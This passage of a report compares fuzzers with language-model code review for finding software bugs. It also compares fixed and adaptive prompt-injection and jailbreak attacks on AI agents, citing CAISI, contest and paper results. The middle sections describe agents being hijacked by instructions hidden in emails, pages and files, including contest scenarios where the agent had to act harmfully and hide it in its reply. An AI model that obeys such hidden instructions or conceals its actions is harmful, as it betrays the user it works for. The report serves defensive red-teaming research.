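| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

A fuzzer depends on its oracle to recognize which inputs trigger a bug. Suppose one random input in a million triggers a bug and the fuzzer runs 1,000 inputs a second, so it triggers the bug about once every 17 minutes. If the bug causes a crash, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it. If the bug only makes the database return a wrong row, the fuzzer discards the input along with the other 999,999. Three runs allow at most 3,000 submissions, and 3,000 inputs chosen at random would have only a 0.3% chance of including one that triggers the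 bug.

The grader compared the program with a repaired version only after the run, so the fuzzer could not use the comparison to decide which inputs to keep. Testers looking for unknown bugs also lack this comparison, because no repaired version exists yet.

### Why the rule barely helped fuzzing

Model-assisted fuzzing found only one of the 21 bugs even with the rule, which should have supplied the missing oracle. One likely obstacle is turning the rule into an automatic check. This can be easy for a compression program, which allows the same round-trip check as the run-length encoder. For a database, a rule such as "the query must return every matching row" is useful only if the tester has another way to tell which rows match.

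Even a perfect check catches a bug only when the generator produces an input that breaks the rule. Suppose a database bug appears only when a query combines four unusual features, and a generator independently includes each one in 5% of its queries. Then 0.05⁴ of the queries, or about 1 in 160,000, will contain all four. If one of the features also needs a particular number that the generator picks one time in 1,000, the rate falls to 1 in 160 million, and at 1,000 queries a second the average wait is almost two days.

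Coverage feedback may not help the fuzzer find the bug sooner. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, note that triggering a logic bug often takes several steps of reasoning that produce no distinctive feedback from the running program. The fuzzer may already have executed every relevant line, in which case it won't keep a query with three of the four features to build on.

A model that reads the code can start from the rule, find the lines meant to enforce it, and construct an input for a case they don't handle. In the symbolic execution trials, the model was given the rule and found 13 bugs while reading the source code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

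The two benchmarks use different bugs and tools but gave similar results. Jazzer found 12 of 54 bugs when told where the vulnerable operations were, up from 8, and the model-assisted fuzzer found 1 of 21 when told which rule was broken, up from 0. Both fuzzers had information about the bug but still had to produce an input that triggered it mostly by trial and error.

Knowing the rule that the program broke helped the methods based on reading much more. With it, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, and informal proofs found 21 instead of 8. The researchers identify "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as the remaining difficulty. A first stage can help with this because every pattern contains a written expectation, and a model red-teamer could receive all the expectations along with the failures. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the benchmark, where the model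 received exactly the rule that was broken. In the grader example, the school has 12 expectations and doesn't know which of them its grader violates in ways the patterns missed.

### What this means for a first stage

The Java results support a short fuzzing run before the model starts. The small run cost $98, or $12 per vulnerability exploited, which made it about as cost-effective as Gondar with GLM-5. The large run exploited the same number of vulnerabilities and was bad value. If the 15-minute figure refers to 50 cores, half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage after about 64 cents of computing. The rest of the day cost about $61 per target and added at most the last 5% for those targets.

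The switching rule would therefore have ended most of these runs early. However, a flat coverage curve can mean either that the program has no bugs left or that the fuzzer has reached bugs it can't trigger. In the large run, the fuzzer reached 21 vulnerabilities it couldn't trigger.

A tester can help the next stage by recording which sensitive operations the fuzzer reached, even when no test failed. Gondar's exploitation agent started from inputs that reached such operations without causing a failure, which an ordinary log would count as passes. For the school's grader, a comparable record might include contradictory answers that received 1 mark out of 2, since they met the expectation but came close to breaking it.

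The logic-bug results mean that time spent writing oracles matters more than the number of inputs, provided the templates produce inputs that would make a faulty program break an oracle's rule.

### How far the results carry

Bug selection accounts for part of the gap in both studies. Anthropic chose logic bugs, which by definition a crash check misses. Its sample is also small, and 17 of the 21 bugs come from two projects. Even if the bugs were a random sample, finding none of the 21 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The difference between code review's 11 and the informal proofs' 8 could easily be due to chance.

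Team Atlanta's benchmark covers 12 types of vulnerability, the same 12 that Gondar supports. It contains few of the memory errors that fuzzers have traditionally been good at finding, because Java largely prevents them. Comparisons on other software can give quite different results. In *Fuzzers vs. AI* (2026), Groß reports that on Chrome's JavaScript engine, a specialised fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities in six months and a language-model system found 45.

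It is hard to tell which bugs are typical. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, an automated code reader from the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 8% were of types that suit fuzzers. But this sample includes only bugs that a code reader found, and earlier fuzzing may have led developers to fix many of the bugs that cause crashes. The company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the findings.

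Gondar's developers also built its benchmark. They injected 15 of the 54 vulnerabilities, took 20 from the contest they had won and based 19 on published vulnerabilities. The conference's reviewers objected that the study compared Gondar with too few competing tools. The developers replied that the academic tools the reviewers named address complementary problems. The contest's final provides some independent support, because the organisers designed the challenges and no team had seen them beforehand. An early version of Gondar found seven of the injected vulnerabilities there and three previously unknown ones. Anthropic, like Gondar's developers, designed the test it used to measure its own model.

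Models may also have memorised bugs from their training data, which a fuzzer can't do. Anthropic's researchers tested this by asking nine models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. Nine of the 21 bugs went unrecognised by every model. In blind code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine, which suggests that it can find bugs it hasn't memorised. It found ten of the other 12. Memory may explain part of that higher rate, though the nine may also be harder to find.

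Recall of published vulnerabilities is less of a concern for the Java benchmark. Team Atlanta classifies 32 of the 54 vulnerabilities as free of this risk because the researchers had injected them or the contest organisers had not published them. For 21 of the other 22, the only public information was descriptions and fixes, or an exploit written for a different setting. The models' logs contained no vulnerability identifiers or distinctive text from public exploits.

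The choice of model matters a great deal when there is no oracle. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only one of Anthropic's 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models with which Gondar exploited 37 to 41 of the Java vulnerabilities. The two sets of bugs are too different to compare directly, but a list of likely locations and an oracle that confirms each success probably help an older model. The scores also exclude 316 other bugs that the models found during the benchmark runs, 189 of which maintainers had already fixed or knew about.

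All these models could read the source code of the program they tested. A red-teamer testing a language model usually can't do anything comparable, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers instead of readable instructions. The red-teamer has to form hypotheses from the model's replies. An agent is an intermediate case, since its tools and permissions are ordinary code that a red-teamer may be able to read.

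Neither study tested a fixed library of patterns. Jazzer uses coverage feedback, which gives it an advantage over a blind generator. But a pattern for ZIP archives can build a valid archive every time, with matching names, lengths and positions, while Jazzer preserves that structure only by chance. Of the 35 vulnerabilities that Gondar exploited and Jazzer missed, 27 involve strict formats, and 12 of those 27 involve archives. A tester who knew to write an archive pattern might catch some of those 12 without a model.

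Each of Gondar's agents writes a short Python script that builds the input, instead of producing the bytes directly. These scripts are already close to patterns. A tester could turn one into a pattern by replacing its fixed file names and sizes with choices from a seeded random number generator and adding the expected result. The mechanical stage could then rerun it on every later version.

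## Experiments and contests comparing fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers have run fixed attacks, like those in a pattern library, and adaptive attacks against the same AI systems to see how much the results differ. Most of these studies concern agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an agent reads them while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

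### An agent that resisted the known attacks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an early comparison, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (published in January 2025 and updated that December). CAISI tested agents built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments called Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each scenario, the agent uses simulated tools to work on a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions to do something harmful.

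The strongest attack in AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded 11% of the time against the tested model. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the same model, using a random subset of tasks from Workspace, one of AgentDojo's four environments. They measured the results on held-out Workspace tasks, so an attack that worked only on the tasks used to develop it would have scored badly. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

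This version of the model resisted the fixed attacks much better than the previous version had, so a tester comparing the two would have been right to report an improvement. But 11% was not a sound estimate of how often a determined attacker could hijack the agent.

The attack with the 81% success rate was already a fixed text when the team ran it on the held-out tasks. A fixed attack can therefore be very strong if someone has recently developed it against the system under test. It can then be added to the known-failure probes. But the model dates from 2024, so neither rate describes current agents.

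### Repeating the same attack

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate, using five harmful tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious script. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 attempts all failing would be less than one in a billion (0.43²⁵). The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so the chance of success must vary greatly from case to case. An attack that fails 25 times in a row probably works less than about 11% of the time, and it may never work. Repetition makes the most difference for attacks that succeed occasionally.

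Unlike a single fixed attempt, an adaptive attack has the advantages of more tries and of feedback from the earlier ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) separates the effects of these two advantages. The researchers gave an attacking language model up to 10 turns to make the target comply with each of 100 forbidden requests, and ran each request 20 times. The attacker saw its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. Overall, it succeeded less often than the same number of independent repeats of its first turn would have, so it benefited from the extra tries but not from the feedback. This was still true after an automatic optimiser improved the attacker's instructions, raising its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

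A study that compares one fixed attempt with dozens of adaptive ones may therefore overstate the value of adapting.

### Gaps on recent models

One of the largest recent comparisons has this problem, but simple arithmetic partly solves it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using hidden instructions collected mostly from real websites. The first attempt at each task used the original text. If it failed, a language model revised the text based on the agent's response and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total.

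If the original text succeeds on a share *p* of the tasks, then 64 plain repeats can be expected to succeed on at most 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴ of them. They reach this ceiling only if every task is equally easy to attack. The third column of the table gives the ceiling for each agent:

| Agent | Original text, one attempt | Ceiling for 64 plain repeats | Up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
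| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.4% |

For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted attacks did far better than repetition could have. GPT-5.5's 0.49% is based on only five successes, but even at the top of its 95% confidence range, the ceiling for repetition would be about 52%. The calculation is less conclusive for the other four agents. Plain repeats would probably fall well short of the ceiling if tasks vary as much as they did in CAISI's test, but only an experiment with 64 repeats of the original text would show whether they do.

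The fixed results were also a poor guide to which agent was safer. The original texts worked about four times as often on Claude Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5, but the adapted attacks worked less than half as often on Claude Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates with the original texts and the highest with the adapted attacks.

Adaptive attacks can also reverse the ranking of defences. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks compromised a browser agent 15.9% of the time with SnapGuard as the defence and 70.4% with DeAction. Adaptive attacks raised these rates to 80.6% and 74.1%, leaving SnapGuard slightly worse than DeAction. DeAction's rate rose only a little, partly because the fixed attacks had already exposed most of its weakness.

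The same pattern appears when the attacker is a user trying to get harmful content from a chatbot. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges found the reply harmful. Fixed templates succeeded 80 times in about 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times in about as many on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). An adaptive search succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The templates found real failures, but their success rates poorly predicted those of the search.

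The effectiveness of a simple attack can also vary between models. Another attack in the study, which made a single attempt without feedback, succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1, only about one percentage point below the adaptive search. A low success rate on one version is therefore no reason to drop simple tests on the next.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of published defences. It tested 12 defences, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In a subset of cases, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

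Other gaps are more moderate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 points higher. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the researchers saved money by running the adaptive ones on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore reflect easier cases.

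The same paper presents a defence that held up. The researchers trained a model to check that each action follows from the user's task, and each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. The researchers tested their own defence, and attackers who concentrate on it may do better, but the result suggests that a large gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks is not inevitable.

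### Papers that report small gaps

Several 2026 papers found that adaptive attackers did only slightly better than fixed attacks. If this were generally true, a mechanical stage could replace much of the red-teaming, so the designs of these studies matter.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, describes a defence that strips commands from untrusted text before the model uses it, and reports that it stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The test covered one model, Gemma 4 26B. The adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, with a budget of 10, so about four attacks in 30 succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for adaptive attacks, 70% to 95%, overlaps the one for fixed attacks, 88% to 97%. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with adaptive attacks succeeding 30% of the time, five times the rate reported for fixed attacks.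 The fixed and adaptive tests also used different scenarios.

Shkolnikov's system has a second layer for which the gap is zero by design. Ordinary code outside the model decides which actions the system may take, and it ignores untrusted text. Adaptive attackers could change what the model wrote, such as its language or format, but never got an action authorised. Shkolnikov proved this property by checking all relevant combinations of inputs, so it holds however clever the attackers are, provided that the surrounding code and the people who configure it are trustworthy.

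*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reports a success rate of 70% for a fixed attack and 81% for an adaptive one. The adaptive attacker knew which of five models it faced and chose, from three to six published templates, the one that had worked best on that model in earlier runs. It wrote nothing new. The fixed attack was the most successful template overall. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared runs made under similar conditions, the gain shrank from about 10 points to between 1.3 and 3.75. Another attacker, which had to use the same template for all five models, gained nothing.

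This experiment measures the value of choosing well from a fixed library, which is useful to know when building a mechanical stage. The average hides a big difference for GPT-5.4 mini, against which the chosen template worked 96% of the time and the fixed one 54%, before any matching of conditions. Running the whole library against each model is therefore safer than running only the template with the best overall record.

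In *AgentRedBench* (2026), adapting to the target added 8.3 points. In a pilot run against Claude Haiku 4.5, 86% of the scenarios succeeded on the first attempt, so later attempts could add little. However, a language model generated those first attempts, whereas a mechanical stage would use a fixed library. The result suggests that a model red-teamer may do much of its useful work before getting any feedback.

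*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in some combinations of defence and environment, nearly all with weak defences that crude fixed attacks could already defeat. The benchmark required its adaptive search to produce a new text, so the search could not reuse the known attacks it had started from. A real attacker would use the old attack if it worked better. Against defences that did stop the fixed attacks, the adaptive search was usually stronger.

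These papers support running a fixed library first. If a known attack already succeeds most of the time, paying a red-teamer to find a better one adds little until the developers have fixed the weakness. None of the papers shows that a fixed library can replace a strong attacker against a well-defended model.

### What 464 people found

Contests show what attacks people can find when they are free to choose their own approach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan AI organised with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted only if it passed the scenario's checks, which in most cases required the agent to take the harmful action and give no sign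 of it in its final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include every failed attempt, while CAISI's 81% describes the best attack after the team had developed it, so the figures are not directly comparable. Success rates were higher when counted by scenario, as participants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

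The prize money comes to about $4.60 per successful attack, but that leaves out most of the cost. If each attempt took one minute, the participants spent about 4,500 hours. At $50 an hour, that time would cost about $226,000, or $26 per success, not counting the models or the organisers. Few teams testing a single product could afford this. A small number of skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results.

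For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. In fuzzing, by contrast, each new discovery tends to take more work than the last. But the contest counted successful texts and removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could make small changes to a text that worked and have it counted again. One group of 63 nearly identical texts from the same participant succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The number of distinct weaknesses must be far smaller than 8,648, and a single pattern could probably replace those 63 texts.

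After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Probes that broke a strong model are therefore good tests for weaker ones, but probes from weak models are almost useless for testing a strong one.

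Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model where they had first worked, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. These probes therefore also need to be replayed several times.

The contest let attackers see the whole conversation and told them exactly which action they had to cause, which is more help than they would usually have. Most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, and newer models have since replaced many of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks, because fixed tests reveal little about how such models differ.

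### Automated and manual attempts

One large data set seems to favour automation over manual attacks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges that asked them to make a protected language model reveal a secret or break some other rule. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

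Fully automated attacks had a success rate of 76.9%, and attacks that combined automation with manual work had a rate of 63.1%. These figures do not compare fixed and adaptive attacks, because many of the automated attacks changed in response to the model's replies, and in 54% of the automated cases the user had also worked by hand.

The comparison also favours automation in other ways. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts and manual ones eight, so persistence alone could explain much of the difference. The researchers had to infer who was using automation, and one of their starting rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. Users also chose their own method, and those able to write an attack program may have been more skilled. However, Mulla and colleagues point out that users tended to automate the harder challenges,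 which would lower automation's overall average.

People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated attacks. This is also partly a selection effect, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. One automated session succeeded only on its 614th attempt. A person working by hand would probably have given up long before that, so it makes sense to have a program try the variations once somebody has a promising idea.

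### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

If a fixed probe makes a system fail, and the oracle is right, the system has a weakness that an attacker can use without a cleverer attack. If the system passes, the tester knows only that this input did not work this time.

The more often weak systems pass a probe set, the less a pass shows that a system is strong. Suppose that half of all systems are strong and always pass, and that 95% of the weak ones also pass because their developers trained them on the same probes. A pass then raises the probability that a system is strong from 50% to only 51%, while a failure proves that it is weak. If the probes are new to the developers and only 20% of weak systems pass, a pass raises the probability to 83%.

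Public collections such as garak's are probably closer to the first case, since any developer can train against them. Private probes and fresh attacks from a recent contest are closer to the second. More clean runs do not solve the problem, because the 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker looks for others.

A defence can pass an adaptive test because the attacker never managed to adapt. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against hijacking, tested it with an automated attacker that learns from its successes. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks.

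A tester can guard against this by first running the red-teamer on a system with a known weakness, much as the school checks its oracles with a dummy grader. If the red-teamer misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the real system is very little evidence that none exists.

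## Field records from production software

Google runs a fuzzer and a language-model agent every day on the live code of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, specialises in JavaScript engines. The agent, BigSleep, reads code, looks for mistakes and writes tests to confirm them. Groß compared the bugs each tool reported between April and September 2026.

### How Fuzzilli and BigSleep work

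Random characters almost never form a valid JavaScript program, so Fuzzilli builds its programs in a simplified language called FuzzIL, which Fuzzilli's documentation describes, and then translates them into JavaScript. Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, gives a short sample, which in JavaScript would be:

```
function f(x) {
    const a = [x, x, x];
    return a.slice(1);
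}
f(13.37);
```

Fuzzilli's mutation engine might replace the 1 with a huge number, call a different method instead of `slice`, or pass the function text. Fuzzilli uses coverage to decide which variations to keep, and reports any program that crashes V8. A second engine generates new code from handwritten rules, then mutates it. Groß and Smith add that JavaScript programs can inspect their own values while running, which helps the fuzzer generate better tests. Fuzzilli uses no language model, so it is a mechanical stage, but its templates and feedback are much richer than those of the school's grader test.

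BigSleep, which grew out of a research project, made its first notable discovery in the database SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). Researchers gave the agent, then based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for any remaining related mistakes. The agent read the surrounding code and identified a possible flaw. Its first test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then found a built-in feature that served the same purpose and wrote a query that crashed the program. SQLite gives a table's row number the special column number −1, and one function used that number to calculate a position in a list without allowing for negative values.

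Existing fuzzers had missed the fault partly because their setups left out the feature or used an older version of the function. The BigSleep team therefore ran the fuzzer AFL on a suitable setup, with starting inputs that contained the necessary keywords, but it did not find the fault in 150 CPU-hours. Even so, the team thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

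V8 is a good test of that opinion because Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer. *JS Engine Security in 2025* (Groß, 2025) describes the version of BigSleep used on V8 as a reasoning model with a code browser, a debugger and a shell for running JavaScript. Since April 2026, BigSleep has run automatically once a day, reviewing new changes and writing a test case for each bug it discovers. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing new code within a few hours. Both tools report through ClusterFuzz, a system that sorts crashes and files them in Chrome's bug tracker.

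### Three counts of the same six months

The ranking of the two tools depends on which reports count:

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many problems with V8's configuration. In one, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Groß regards these as legitimate bugs, but they have little effect on security. Counting only reports labelled as vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

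The second row still includes duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. Keeping only reports marked as fixed would not solve this. For example, ClusterFuzz filed one of Fuzzilli's bugs on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test case no longer crashed V8. No developer had worked on the report, which was probably a duplicate of a bug that somebody had just fixed. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by their stack traces, which list the functions running at the time of a crash, and these two traces differed slightly.

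Groß therefore calls a report actionable only if at least one code fix refers to it and nobody marked it as a duplicate or intended behaviour. This rule removes 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports labelled as vulnerabilities and 50 of BigSleep's 95. Counting all the labelled reports would have overestimated Fuzzilli's yield almost fivefold.

BigSleep's final lead of 45 to 37 is too small to show that it is the better tool. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities were equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. The rule may also favour Fuzzilli, because Fuzzilli usually runs on new code first, and when both tools find a bug, the later report is normally marked as the duplicate.

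Groß does not compare the two systems' cost per bug. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done the same for BigSleep, and it has not tuned either system to minimize that cost. A comparison now would partly reflect how much effort engineers had put into cutting costs. The V8 record therefore cannot provide the price ratio *c*, which determines how long blind testing remains more cost-effective.

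### How far the two tools overlap

Only 25% of the specific bugs reported in those six months overlapped, but Groß notes that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix bugs quickly. If Fuzzilli reports a bug in the morning and an engineer fixes it that afternoon, BigSleep can't report it when it reviews the code that night, even if it would have found it.

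Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both tools could in principle find about 60% of them. The lower figure covers only what both tools actually reported. An experiment like this can overestimate overlap if it gives a tool more time or a narrower target than it has in daily use, or if the model has memorized old bugs from its training data.

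The difference matters for estimating how many bugs both tools missed. Suppose BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with 16 found by both, or about a quarter of the 66 distinct ones. BigSleep then found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 43%. If it also found 43% of all the vulnerabilities, there were about 104 in total, and both tools missed 38. If both had found 31 of the same vulnerabilities instead, the overlap would be about 60%, and the same calculation would give a total of about 54, with only three missed. Both totals are probably too low, because some bugs are hard for either tool to find.

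Tools of the same kind can also disagree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports on a test by the security firm Echo, in which three language models checked the same three software packages. Only one of the 121 potential flaws was flagged by all three. Each model ran once, and many of the potential flaws may not be real. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement between Fuzzilli and BigSleep may be due to chance, and that a second run of either tool would find some bugs that only the other had reported.

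Even if the true overlap is 60%, four in ten of the vulnerabilities were within reach of only one tool.

### Bugs that suit one tool

BigSleep found two bugs in V8 in 2025 that show what a fuzzer can miss. The first involved new JavaScript syntax that V8 handled inconsistently at two stages of processing. Groß considers this bug relatively easy to discover, but the fuzzers could not find it because they did not yet support the syntax. In the hit formula, *p* was zero until somebody updated the generator.

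The second bug appeared only in enormous programs. V8 stored the position of error-handling code in a 28-bit number, which can represent positions up to 256 MB, but it allowed compiled code of up to 512 MB. Past 256 MB, the stored number lost its highest bit and V8 jumped to the wrong place. Someone reading the code can notice that the two limits don't match, but a fuzzer would have to generate a huge program by chance, and most fuzzers keep their inputs small for speed.

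*Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, calls fuzzing especially effective at finding bugs that come from interactions between distant parts of the code or from combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. A model that reads code usually tests a connection only if it has some reason to suspect one, while a fuzzer combines operations regardless and can try far more combinations.

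Fuzzers are weak at finding bugs that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, according to Groß and Smith. The same input may fail on one run and pass on the next. Language models have recently found bugs of this kind in Firefox.

### Old bugs in Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a search that led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150. A summary on daily.dev lists 180 of these bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, counting all releases and all sources of bug reports.

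Some of the 271 bugs were in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively, including a flaw in how Firefox optimises WebAssembly, a low-level language for web programs. Others were 15 or 20 years old. For one of the timing bugs, the model's test sent thousands of items to Firefox to slow down a copying step, which made the bug much easier to trigger.

Firefox stored the number of rows that an HTML table cell covers in a 16-bit field, which can hold values up to 65,535. It capped ordinary values at a safe limit, but the special value 0, which extends a cell to the end of its part of the table, bypassed the cap. A cell with that value therefore overflowed the field in a table with more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers missed this bug for years. A pattern that combined special values with row counts just above common limits would probably have found it with little computation,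 but someone would first have had to think of that combination.

Mozilla had tried having older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, read risky code and report problems, but they raised too many false alarms. Its new system, built on its fuzzing infrastructure, lets the model write and run tests. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead explains that a test for memory errors succeeds only if it triggers Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects them. Otherwise, the model has to keep working. Grinstead counted fewer than 15 false positives, mostly from tests that had changed a precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing.

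The Firefox result is a less direct comparison than the V8 one, because fuzzers had been testing Firefox for many years before the model did. With many of the bugs, an attacker who already controls the process that displays a web page can also break out into the rest of the browser. Mozilla allowed the model to modify that process to imitate such an attacker. Such bugs are notoriously hard to find with fuzzing, so part of the total comes from an area that fuzzers had barely tested.

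Chrome shows a similar jump. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google. That total does not show how many bugs each method found.

### OSS-Fuzz and the limits of coverage

Google started OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, in 2016. By August 2023, the service had helped find and fix more than 10,000 flaws across 1,000 projects, according to Help Net Security. Google (2024) put the total at over 11,000 vulnerabilities after eight years.

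To fuzz a library, a tester needs a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's input to one of the library's functions. The fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches. In an experiment that Google (2023) describes, harnesses written by a language model covered new code and exposed a known vulnerability that the existing fuzzing had missed. By November 2024, this approach had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects with a long history of fuzzing. The model wrote the harnesses before the runs, so the fuzzing itself was still mechanical.

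One of the newly found bugs was in cJSON, a library for reading and writing JSON. Fuzzers had already been testing the affected function through a human-written harness without triggering the fault. Google notes that line coverage does not measure every path or state, and that the same code can behave differently under different settings.

In a February 2026 report for Anthropic, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 found a bug in CGIF, a library that handles GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which keeps a table of pixel sequences that have already appeared and replaces repeats with short codes. When the table is full, the program inserts a "clear" code and starts a new table. CGIF's code relied on the assumption that the compressed image would always be smaller than the original, so it did not reserve enough memory for the rare exceptions.

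Clear codes take up space without representing any pixels. In an ordinary image, compression saves far more space than these codes add, so the line that inserts them causes no harm. The output exceeds the memory allocated for it only if an image fills the LZW table while barely compressing. A fuzzer could therefore execute every line and take every branch without exposing the fault. Claude recognised from its knowledge of LZW that the output would not always fit, and constructed an image that made it overflow.

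### NOVA and other vendors' totals

NOVA, the code reader from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, produced 14,090 findings in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Only 85 matched anything in the public record, and most of those were publicly reported two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

Memory and calculation errors accounted for 557 of the findings, or 4%. Fuzzers are also suited to finding faults that exhaust a program's resources or make it unavailable, which bring the total to 1,121, or 8%. Most of the other findings do not cause a crash. For example, a program may check who a user is but not whether that user may see a particular file.

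The 8% also depends on which projects NOVA examined. Help Net Security notes that NOVA's findings in PHP, Java and Python were mainly faulty access rules, while those in C and C++ were concentrated in memory errors. For a library written in C, the share of findings suited to fuzzing would probably be much higher.

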